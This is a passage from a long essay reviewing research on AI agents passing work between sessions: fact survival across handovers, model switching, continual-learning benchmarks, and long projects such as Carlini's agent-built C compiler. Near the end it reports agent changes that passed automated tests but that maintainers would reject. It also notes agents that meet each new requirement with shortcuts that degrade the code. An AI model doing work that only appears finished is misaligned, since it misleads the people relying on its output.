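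Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured how many facts from a brief survived six handovers. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and quantities. At each handover, a model saw only the previous message and had to write out the whole brief again. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five formats. A much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61 to 82%.

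The losses did not follow pⁿ exactly. In most formats, the stronger model lost facts mainly when it first converted the brief, and almost none after that. The weaker model lost 20% of the facts when it first put them into JSON, but only about five percentage points more over the next five handovers. Some facts are evidently more fragile than others, and once those are lost, the rest survive better than pⁿ predicts. Extrapolating from the first handover can therefore exaggerate the eventual loss.

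Wrong names survived handovers about as often as correct ones. In chains of the weaker model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handover. Three handovers later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message could have exposed the mistake. Accurate copying therefore preserves an error that is already in the notes, and someone has to check them against an outside source. The error did not measurably damage the other eleven facts, though one that other facts depended on might have.

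### Why summaries of summaries lose more

Copying twelve facts is easier than deciding which observations will matter later. Liu (2026) studied this harder problem in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, lamps show how to set two dials, which the player must set correctly before pressing a button. The game's designer can state all the rules in 300 characters, and an agent given this statement almost always succeeds.

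Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain wrote a note of up to 300 characters, based only on the note it had received and its own round. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had in its fourth round. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent had in its third round or earlier.

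Two further arrangements show where the loss comes from. The table gives average scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in rounds five to eight, on the ten games where its chain lost the most.

| Arrangement | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Chain; each note draws on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| Chain; each note draws on the full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| Chain; each agent receives the full record instead of a note | 4.29 |
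| One agent with its whole history | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played every round, so changing agents did not itself lower the score. Condensing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 points, and repeatedly condensing earlier notes lowered it by another 1.82. Across all 56 games, the total loss was only 0.64 points, and letting the writer of the notes read the full record recovered 0.39 of them.

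Liu's explanation is that some rules become clear only after several rounds. An agent that sees a lamp blink once may have no reason to mention it. The next agent sees a different pattern and doesn't mention that either, so neither agent can compare the two. Asking for evidence, or for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, barely helped. Notes five times as long raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations that the agent couldn't yet explain.

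Liu also checked the notes fact by fact. With the two strongest models, a correct fact survived to the next note 87 to 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14 to 15% of the time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, losses and gains balance when 0.11x = 0.14(1 − x), where x is the share of facts in the notes, so x = 56%. The actual share levelled off at about 50%. The chain reached the same kind of limit as an organisation that forgets as much as it learns. Wrong statements were uncommon, but the next agent repeated them in its note 49 to 60% of the time and corrected them only 16 to 20% of the time.

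Liu modelled the experiment on the video-game chains in which people learned about as fast as a lone player. People may be better than agents at passing on what they learn, but the tasks also differed. Liu changed the layout in every round, so a player could not pass on a successful route, and many of the rules took more than one round to discover. Liu did not test people on these games.

The practical advice is to write each summary from the original record instead of the last summary. That was easy in Liu's experiment because the eight short rounds fit in a context window. At 600,000 tokens a day, the heat pump study would produce 36 million tokens in sixty sessions. An agent summarizing that record would have to search it rather than read it all at once, and could again miss a connection that nobody had noticed.

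### When only the document is passed on

Each session may also damage the work product, which is a further risk for an agent that inherits nothing else. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They asked a model to make a change and then, in a separate session, to reverse it. For example, the model would split a ledger into one file per expense type, then merge them back into one file in date order. If it made no mistakes, the result would match the original.

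After ten such pairs of edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content. Most of the damage came from a few large failures. About half of the Opus 4.6 runs had no pair of edits that lowered the score by ten points or more. Opus preserved 94.2% of the content in the first pair. At that rate it would have kept 55% after ten pairs, but it kept 73%. As in Zeng's experiment, extrapolating from the first step overestimated the later losses.

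Large, sudden losses should be easier to catch than gradual ones, for instance by comparing each version with the last. But the best models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, so counting the entries in a ledger would miss much of the damage.

Python programs were the exception, and 17 of the 19 models tested preserved them almost perfectly. The models could not run the programs in the main experiment, so automated tests do not explain this result. The models may have had more training on code. A market study is more like the documents that degraded than like a Python program.

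Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as an intentional stress test. Laban and colleagues did not test an agent that remembered earlier edits, so some of the damage may come from editing itself rather than the lack of memory. The results date from spring 2026. OpenAI's models had gone from preserving 15% of the content to preserving 72% in 16 months, and newer ones may do better still.

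### Changing the model partway through

A project that lasts months may well outlast the model that started it. Developers also switch between programming agents from different companies, and dos Santos Filho (2026) notes in *ESAA-Conversational* that each agent keeps its own private log. Decisions made with one are therefore not reliably available to the next. He proposes a shared log that every agent can read, but he reports using it only during its own development and makes no comparison.

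Even when the new model sees the whole conversation, it can behave differently because another model wrote the earlier part. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models, with the second model writing only the final reply. On a test where instructions accumulated over three turns, switching changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points, compared with using the same model throughout. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano gained most when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, probably because it continued a format that already followed the instructions. On questions about a passage, models sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers instead of rereading the passage, which was still in the context window.

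*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied switching models partway through software repairs. The researchers used a cheaper and a stronger model from each of two companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The new model always received the files as the first had left them, but the researchers varied how much of the first model's record it received. The table shows how much of the gap in solve rate between the cheaper and the stronger model each arrangement recovered. At 0%, the pair did no better than the cheaper model alone, and at 100% it did as well as the stronger one.

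| Switch | Full record | Summary by the first model | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| Luna to Sol | 36% | 40% | 84% |
| Opus to Haiku | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| Sol to Luna | 79% | 72% | 53% |

Stronger models did better without the weaker model's record, while weaker models benefited from the stronger model's record. A plausible explanation is that the stronger model follows some of the weaker one's mistaken approaches when it can see them. Removing the record leaves the weaker model's mistakes in the files, which may be why Opus still recovered only 64%. In *Handoff Debt*, the full record helped every successor, but those models were all similar in size.

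In that situation, starting again can be better than any handover. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full record, a repair cost $1.61 on average and succeeded 69% of the time. Abandoning Haiku's work and giving Opus the original files would have cost $0.90, including the money spent on Haiku's attempt, and succeeded 79% of the time. Much of the extra cost came from Opus rereading Haiku's long record at every step. With the GPT models, a takeover was cheaper than starting again, but fewer repairs succeeded.

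Stronger models were not at a disadvantage in every kind of work. On questions that required long web searches, Sol recovered 96% of the difference when it took over from Luna with the full record. A web page is just as informative to a stronger model when a weaker one found it, but a weaker model's diagnosis of a bug may be wrong. If the heat pump manufacturer moved to a better model on day 30, the interview transcripts would probably still be useful, but the new model might do well to reconsider the conclusions drawn from them.

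## Whether agents improve from one task to the next

If the heat pump manufacturer next wanted a study of the Czech market, the analyst who wrote the Polish one would probably work faster and write a better report. She would distrust trade association figures from the start, know how to get installers to talk about prices, and remember which chapters the board didn't read. An agent with good notes could resume the Polish study every morning for sixty days and still do no better on the Czech one than if it had never worked on Poland.

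AI researchers use the term "continual learning" for getting better through experience, which learning curves measure in firms. An agent has learned in this sense if it does a task better after doing similar tasks than it would have without them.

### The case that workers must learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that AI could not replace most employees until it could learn on the job, however capable it was otherwise.

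Patel starts from the view that employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. His video editors became very good by noticing many small things about his tastes and his audience's. The studies of surgeons and stock analysts support part of this view, because those professionals' results depended on experience in a particular workplace.

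Patel says that language models do not improve this way. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. The models did learn within a session. When he rewrote a model's first few paragraphs and showed it the result, its later suggestions became good, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

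He also considers the substitutes for such learning too weak. He compares written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil notes on what went wrong, a method by which no pupil would learn to play. Compaction loses the reasons for decisions, so Claude Code often undid an optimisation that he and the agent had worked hard to find. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, requires someone to build a practice environment for each part of the job, and his editors never needed one.

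If these premises are right, a model could do most of the separate tasks in a job but still be unable to take over the job itself. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. In a December 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he expected progress to be gradual and human-level continual learning to take perhaps another five to ten years.

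The conclusion also assumes that people with practice stay ahead of a model without it. Patel accepts that models may start above the average person at many tasks. If a model started far enough ahead, an employer might not care that it never improved, and each new model raises the starting level for every user. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under the essay that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was usually holding AI back. On programming tasks, for instance, agents still did worse than people who had only three hours, which leaves little time to learn on the job. Agents have since become much better at tasks of that length, so on-the-job learning should now account for more of the remaining gap.

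### Comparing an agent with and without its past

An agent's scores may rise over a series of tasks because the later tasks are easier, and a strong model may score well without learning anything. To rule out both possibilities, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same tasks. The stateful version keeps its experience of earlier tasks, while the stateless version starts each task afresh. The difference between their scores is the gain. To compare different kinds of task, the researchers divide it by the headroom, which is the most the stateless version could have improved:

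normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless).

A system that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 has captured half of its headroom, and so has one that rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six series. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers the layout can often answer after a single query and score 0.93.

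Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model scored 22.05 out of 40 with its history from earlier tasks and 8.20 without it. Its normalised gain was 43.6%, since it gained 13.85 of a possible 31.80 points. A few saved queries cannot explain so large a difference. For the benchmark's top-ranked system, much of the gain on this series came from questions on which the stateless version scored zero.

### Keeping everything against keeping notes

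The systems differ in what they carry from one task to the next. Some keep the full history in the context window. In the notepad system, the model rewrites its notes every turn. Mem0 extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each task. Claude Code and Codex continue one conversation across tasks, using compaction. The table shows normalised gain averaged over the six series for three of the five models tested.

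| Model | What carries over | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code with compaction | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex with compaction | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
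| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15 |

The best system captured about a quarter of its headroom, and most of the dedicated memory systems did worse than keeping the full history. The exact ranking is uncertain. The confidence interval for GPT-5.4 with its full history runs from 11% to 29%, and the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page gives slightly different figures, with Claude Code and the full history tied at 24.1% and GPT-5.4's notepad at 15.6%. The safer conclusion is that elaborate memory systems had no clear advantage.

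In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, and a human baseline was in preparation. The series are also short enough that keeping most of the history is practical, which it would not be over months of work.

### What a small gain can mean

The average hides large differences between the six series. The percentages below follow from the published totals for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history.

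| Series | What an agent could reuse | Headroom captured | Systems (of 12) that did worse with their past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Past sales, growth rates | 71% | 0 |
| Database questions | Layout, units | 25% | 0 |
| Radio monitoring | Channels that are temporarily silent | 24% | 0 |
| Software repairs | Where things are, how to run tests | 23% | 4 |
| Patient survival | Risk factors common to several studies | 7% | 7 |
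| Poker | Opponents' habits | 3% | 5 |

Asawa and colleagues describe the gains on software repairs, patient survival and poker as minimal. Despite the 23% figure for software repairs, the average gain across all 12 systems was only about 0.6 points out of 19. The researchers ran each stateless version only once. With GPT-5.4, the stateless score ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the system, a spread as large as most of the gains.

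A small gain may mean that there was little worth remembering, that the agent could easily look it up again, or that it failed to learn. For software repairs, the second explanation is the most plausible. Even the stateless agent received the whole repository, which contained much of what it might have remembered, and it could often find the right file with one search. Some of the repairs may also have had little in common.

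Results on the patient survival series look more like a failure to learn. An agent receives data from five fictional medical studies in turn and estimates survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study's data are not enough to identify some of these groups, but experts had confirmed that earlier studies contained reusable knowledge. In one run, an agent had seen the relevant variables earlier but decided that 28 of the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and submitted the same estimates for all 28.

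In poker, a player who knew the opponents' strategies would win about 9.5 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a fixed compulsory bet), while the best system won 2.9. One opponent called every bet and never bluffed, a pattern that is easy to describe in text. The agents therefore either failed to notice such habits or failed to exploit them, so the result does not show that text is a poor way to pass on what they learned.

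Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the stateless agent a note from an expert who knows the series. If the note did not help, there was nothing to gain from remembering earlier tasks. If the note helped much more than giving the agent its own memory did, the agent with memory had failed to learn.

Some large gains show the value of keeping facts, which is closer to resuming one long job than to getting better at a kind of job. In the sales series, the company deletes its older sales records, so an agent that keeps them has more data for each forecast and would do better even if its forecasting skills stayed the same. In radio monitoring, an agent similarly benefits from remembering channels that have gone quiet.

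The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to ordinary office work. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, in which later assignments draw on findings, methods or preferences from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, with one chance to revise each assignment after feedback. These figures do not measure learning, because no run reset the agent's memory for comparison. Failing an assignment ended the series, so the 23.3% is the product of the pass rates at the five stages, which ranged from 66 to 86% of the assignments the agent reached.

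### Agents and people learning the same games

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed the 20 text games in *Learn2Play Bench* to compare agents with people. The games have hidden and often perverse rules. In one, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Each player played a game five or ten times. The researchers put scores on a common scale and measured improvement as the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three.

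| Player | Highest score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| OpenCode with Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| OpenCode with GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Opus 5 with no memory of earlier rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

The best agents improved more than twice as much as the average person, but they could write programs to work out the rules, while the people, who were students, could not use code. On the other hand, the row for the best person makes people look better because it combines the results of whichever of the 21 to 30 players did best in each game.

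This result weakens the claim that models do not improve with practice, but it fits Patel's observation that they improve within a session. The agents in these runs could still see their earlier rounds, and Opus 5 did not improve at all when it couldn't see them. Ten rounds of a game are also weak evidence of whether agents would improve over six months in a job.

Earlier lessons will help an agent with the Czech study only if they carry over when the details change. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the characters or layout in every round of some games while keeping the underlying rules. Compared with games where nothing changed, Opus 5's improvement fell from 4.1 to 3.5 points per round, and Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. In a game about pleasing a succession of bosses, Opus 5 had learned to predict a boss's preferences from the objects on the desk. It scored 137 in a late round,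 while Sonnet 5 tested every new boss from scratch and scored 67. In the Czech study, the comparable skill would be knowing how to interview distributors anywhere, not just knowing the Polish ones.

### When old knowledge does harm

Halfway through the database series, Asawa and colleagues added a column with updated electronics prices but left the old one in place. An agent that relied on what it had learned would still get an answer from the old column, with no error message to show that the price was out of date. Systems often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

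One model, Sonnet 4.6, did much worse with a notepad in the poker series, where the opponent changed several times. It won 115 big blinds over 120 hands with the notepad, compared with 317 when it treated every hand as its first and 340 with its full history. A plausible explanation is that it applied its notes on one opponent to the next, whereas the full history also included the hands that each conclusion was based on.

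Agents can also overreact to the latest result. In the sales series, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After its overall score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it forecast that annual sales would grow from 321 to 580 over the next five years. Its general view of demand in New York should have changed much less.

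An agent can turn a single failure into an overly broad rule. In one of the games by Li and colleagues, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. After an agent tried one combination and failed, later instructions in its prompt forbade whole classes of combinations it had never tested. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three rounds. The researchers suggest linking each rule to the events behind it, which would let the agent see that this rule was based on one attempt.

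Noticing that a fact has expired is even harder when nobody says so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information contradicted a stored memory. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question and struggled to recognise that one change should cast doubt on related memories. For example, if a competitor bought the manufacturer's main distributor, an agent should question the discounts the distributor had promised, even if nobody mentioned them.

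Better fact extraction does not necessarily help. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that outdated records harmed a memory system that extracted facts with a language model more than one that used rigid text patterns, because the patterns had rejected many of those records. However, after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the harm from outdated records was statistically significant only for a system that combined several methods.

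### Ways to carry experience forward

Keeping the full history avoids having to decide in advance what will matter. In tests of several memory methods by Li and colleagues, it gave the largest improvement on average across three models:

| What carries over | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Full history | 11.4 |
| Written reflections on each round (Reflexion) | 10.0 |
| Reasoning lessons from successes and failures (ReasoningBank) | 6.7 |
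| A revised prompt and program (EvoTest) | 6.2 |
| Procedures from successful rounds only (Agent Workflow Memory) | 0.8 |
| Nothing | −1.6 |

The full history has only a small advantage over reflections, and with Opus 5 alone, reflections and reasoning lessons did slightly better. The full history also cost more, at $3.09 per round with Opus 5 compared with $0.79 for reflections, because the harness resent it with each action. The poor result for procedures suggests that much of what is worth learning comes from failures.

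Curated notes are cheaper and easier for a person to check, but the agent has to recognise a lesson before it can record it. Retrieval lets the store grow far beyond the context window, but the agent has to both find the right memory and use it. In difficult cases from *When Does Memory Help?*, the retrieved memories included the correct value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A test that checked only retrieval would have counted all 55 as successes.

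Periodic reorganisation, as in Anthropic's dreaming, can find patterns that don't appear in any single session. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, each run can draw on up to 100 past sessions and leaves the original memory intact, so developers can revert to it if a lesson turns out to be wrong. Anthropic also lets them review changes before they take effect. There is still little evidence of its benefits. Besides Harvey's sixfold increase in completion rates, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* cites the retailer Rakuten, whose agents made 97% fewer first-attempt errors after they began keeping ordinary notes between sessions. Customers in product announcements are likely to be among the most successful users.

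Updating the weights would come closest to how people learn, since the agent would not need to retrieve a lesson to use it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. The *Continual Learning Exam* traces the problem to research from 1989. A company's work also provides little training data, often with no clear signal of which actions were good. And if each customer had its own weights, the developer would have to run many separate models and repeat the training whenever a better model came out.

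Some developers already make frequent weight updates that all their users share. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has trained its Composer model on users' sessions and released new versions as often as every five hours. This training can make the model better at programming in general, but it doesn't teach the model one customer's preferences. *Continual Learning Bench* and the other two benchmarks didn't test weight updates, so they don't show whether such updates work better than notes.

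### Whether better notes will be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Patel in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that models learn from what they read in the context window, and that this is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought this learning, combined with the broad skills models gain from training, might be enough for most purposes, and that there was a good chance developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. He said that Claude Code users rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

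Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the code base serves as an external memory that most jobs lack. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding the point, since the model had learned by reading in one session what would take a new employee months. The results on *Continual Learning Bench* fit both views. Memory helped little on software repairs, where the agent could reread the code, and much more on sales forecasts, where the company had deleted the records.

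A more detailed version of this reply is that new models, which arrive every few months, improve general ability, so notes only have to supply knowledge of the particular workplace. After each task, the agent writes a few short notes, which it reads in every later session, and longer documentation, which it can look up. If it did ten tasks a day and wrote 1,000 tokens of short notes for each, the notes would take 50 days to fill half of a million-token context window. By then, a newer model might be able to condense them, and much of the detail could move into the documentation.

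On this view, agents make poor use of notes because developers have only begun to train them for it. Writing a good note is difficult because the agent must work out what it knows that a new session would not. Developers could train this skill by rewarding a session based on how well later sessions do using its notes, and penalizing long notes. They would include some unrelated tasks so that the model also learned when to ignore a note.

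There is some evidence that training helps. *Learning Stateful Predictive Knowledge From Experience* (2026) reports significant gains from training agents to maintain explicit predictions about specific situations, though this requires more computing during training. In the games by Li and colleagues, models improved more in their own developers' harnesses than in OpenCode. Opus 5 improved by 27.1 points in its developer's harness and 21.3 in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 22.2 and 14.5. The researchers attribute the difference partly to training with those harnesses, although the harnesses also differ in other ways. Training also has plenty of room to improve agents' use of memory when they ignore 45% of the correct facts available to them.

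The objection to this is that notes cannot fully capture skill and judgement, much as Naur argued about understanding a program. Patel's saxophone example illustrates the point but overstates the difficulty, because his pupils cannot play at all and a model already has a great deal of skill. The model is more like an experienced saxophonist reading notes on what a new bandleader likes.

Some preferences are still hard to describe, and Patel's editors probably could not list everything they know about his taste. But notes can include examples as well as rules. The model that helped with his essay improved after seeing paragraphs he had rewritten, so the next session could start with those paragraphs. Six months of work would produce thousands of examples, however, and the agent would have to choose which to read.

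Some judgement can also be written down in a sentence. In another of the games by Li and colleagues, an agent had to assign hotel guests to rooms without breaking various taboos. It knew the rules but gave away rooms too freely, leaving no safe room for the last guest. It concluded that it should reserve rooms in advance, and did so in the next round. Its score rose from 100 to 115, though the guests had also changed.

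Greenblatt thinks people and models differ only in degree. People are better at judging whether their own work went well, and they learn more from each attempt. Models' weaknesses in these two areas would affect weight updates as well as notes. For example, the agent that forbade itself to combine gems drew the wrong conclusion from a single failure, and training on that conclusion would have been no better than writing it down.

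The advantage of full histories shows that current notes leave out useful information. It doesn't show that text cannot convey a skill, because a full history is also text. Researchers could test whether text can convey a skill by giving one copy of a model its past work to read, training another copy on the same work, and comparing them on new tasks of the same kind. The work would have to cover months, since Patel's claim is about what an editor knows after half a year.

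## How restarting agents do on long projects

Most tests of memory and handovers use jobs that an agent can finish within hours. A few projects have run for days or months, which makes them more directly relevant to whether a series of sessions can do long work. They are also harder to interpret, because nobody ran the same project twice with different kinds of memory. To judge a good result, readers need to know what later sessions inherited, who supplied the context, and which people the agents were compared with.

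### A compiler written in 2,000 sessions

The most detailed account is Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler. Each agent ran in a restart loop like Huntley's. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system for three processor families. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites. The work cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session.

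Every session started in a fresh copy of the computing environment, with the code, its version history, and progress files from earlier sessions. In his prompt, Carlini told the agents to update the progress files often. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. An agent claimed a task by saving a small text file with the task's name, and the others then chose something else. No agent was in charge, and most took the next obvious problem. Carlini found that agents still spent significant time getting oriented, especially on large projects.

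The agents had no internet access, so their knowledge of C came from their weights. Carlini supplied the goal, a few design decisions and the tests. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Near the end, agents frequently broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes.

Carlini also had to step in when the project got stuck on the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. The kernel was a single large job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini's solution was a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the agents had to check only the files their own compiler had handled, so different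 agents could fix different bugs at the same time. They could do this without remembering earlier sessions, but the idea for the test came from a person who had followed the whole project.

The comparison with human work is rough. Carlini says that $20,000 is a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost, but nobody timed a person or a team on the same job. The compiler's output runs less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations turned off, and Carlini rates the compiler's own code as reasonable but well below an expert's. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

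Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults and mostly failed, because fixes kept breaking other things. That would be expected if no agent understood the whole design during its session, but the model's ability may have mattered just as much. He had given earlier models the same task, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 got much further, although he does not say whether the harness was the same.

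### Proofs that a computer can check

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checkable proof of the theorem, working largely autonomously for 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

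Much of the context was public. Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995, and mathematicians had spent years developing ways to write such arguments so that software can verify them. The human comparison is a community project that began in 2024 and had not finished. This compares calendar time rather than hours of work, but the gap between 11 days and more than two years is too large to dismiss.

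Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a similar project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. This kind of work had historically required years of expert effort. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs and show that each one exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of the computer it runs on.

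According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, into precise statements to prove. This meant nobody had to tell Claude what each library's users wanted. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs and, while doing so, found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

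It is unclear what each session passed to the next in this project, but this may not have mattered much between libraries, because a proof about one rarely needs anything from a proof about another. By METR's criterion, the project was therefore many separate tasks. Still, the proof for a single program of 18,000 machine instructions ran to roughly 600,000 lines. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence about long work, because its later theorems depend on earlier ones.

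The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 is harder to use as evidence about memory. Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to show that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof. The agents' combined running time was up to 880,000 hours, but most of it ran in parallel, and it is unclear what the agents passed to one another. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI also disagree about who supplied the context. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

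### Why these projects suited agents that restart

All of these projects relied mainly on public knowledge. A model's weights contain a great deal about C, number theory and processor instructions, and the agents had little to learn about any particular organisation, so q in the earlier worked example was close to 1 before anyone wrote notes.

They also had an automatic check of progress, which partly replaces a handover note. A new session on the compiler could run the tests and choose a failing one to fix, even if the previous session had described its work poorly. A check also limits the harm from false notes. If an agent wrongly records that a feature works, the next test run will show the error. Proof checkers are stricter, because they accept a theorem only if every step follows.

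The heat pump study has neither advantage. The board's dislike of franchises is not public, and no program can test whether a sales estimate for southern Poland is right. If the estimate is too high, the manufacturer might not find out until three years later, when it has unsold pumps.

Such checks take work to prepare. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, and the verification project began with tests that other programmers had written over many years. As in microtask programming, the short sessions look more productive than they were if this preparation isn't counted. But a person can write a test once and every later session can use it, so the preparation work per session falls as a project gets longer.

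### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Tests cover only what someone thought to test. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three widely used Python projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the automated tests for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they weren't told which changes came from agents.

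The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their standard is somewhat inconsistent. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

Missing context explains only part of the rejections. A regular contributor knows the project's conventions and which other parts of the program rely on a function, but someone who fails to fix a bug has usually misunderstood it. Newer models also improved without any memory of the projects. The main change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was that maintainers had fewer complaints about code quality. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the rejection rate for current agents is probably lower.

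The agents also got only one attempt. Human contributors normally revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and the projects had accepted the 47 human changes at the end of that process. If an agent could revise its work, it would learn some of the unwritten standards from the comments. An agent that saved the comments in notes might need fewer of them on the next change, while an agent that inherited only the code would get the same complaint again.

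Problems of this kind can accumulate when agents build on their own code. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark from 2026, has an agent write a small program and then repeatedly extend it to meet new requirements. In the first published results, none of the 11 models completed every stage of any problem. The code became more repetitive in about 90% of runs, and in 80% its complexity became more concentrated in a few functions. Human-written projects stayed about the same over time. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not stop the decline.

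Carlini noticed the same tendency and assigned one agent to merge duplicate code. A lack of memory could cause duplication, because an agent starting a new session may rewrite a function that already exists. But it can find most functions by searching the code. A more important cause may be that an agent has a reason to meet the next requirement in each session but little reason to make the program easier to extend. A person who expects to maintain the program next year has a reason to avoid shortcuts that would make that work harder, but an agent can be given that concern only through its instructions or training.

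### Three sessions that proposed the same subsystem

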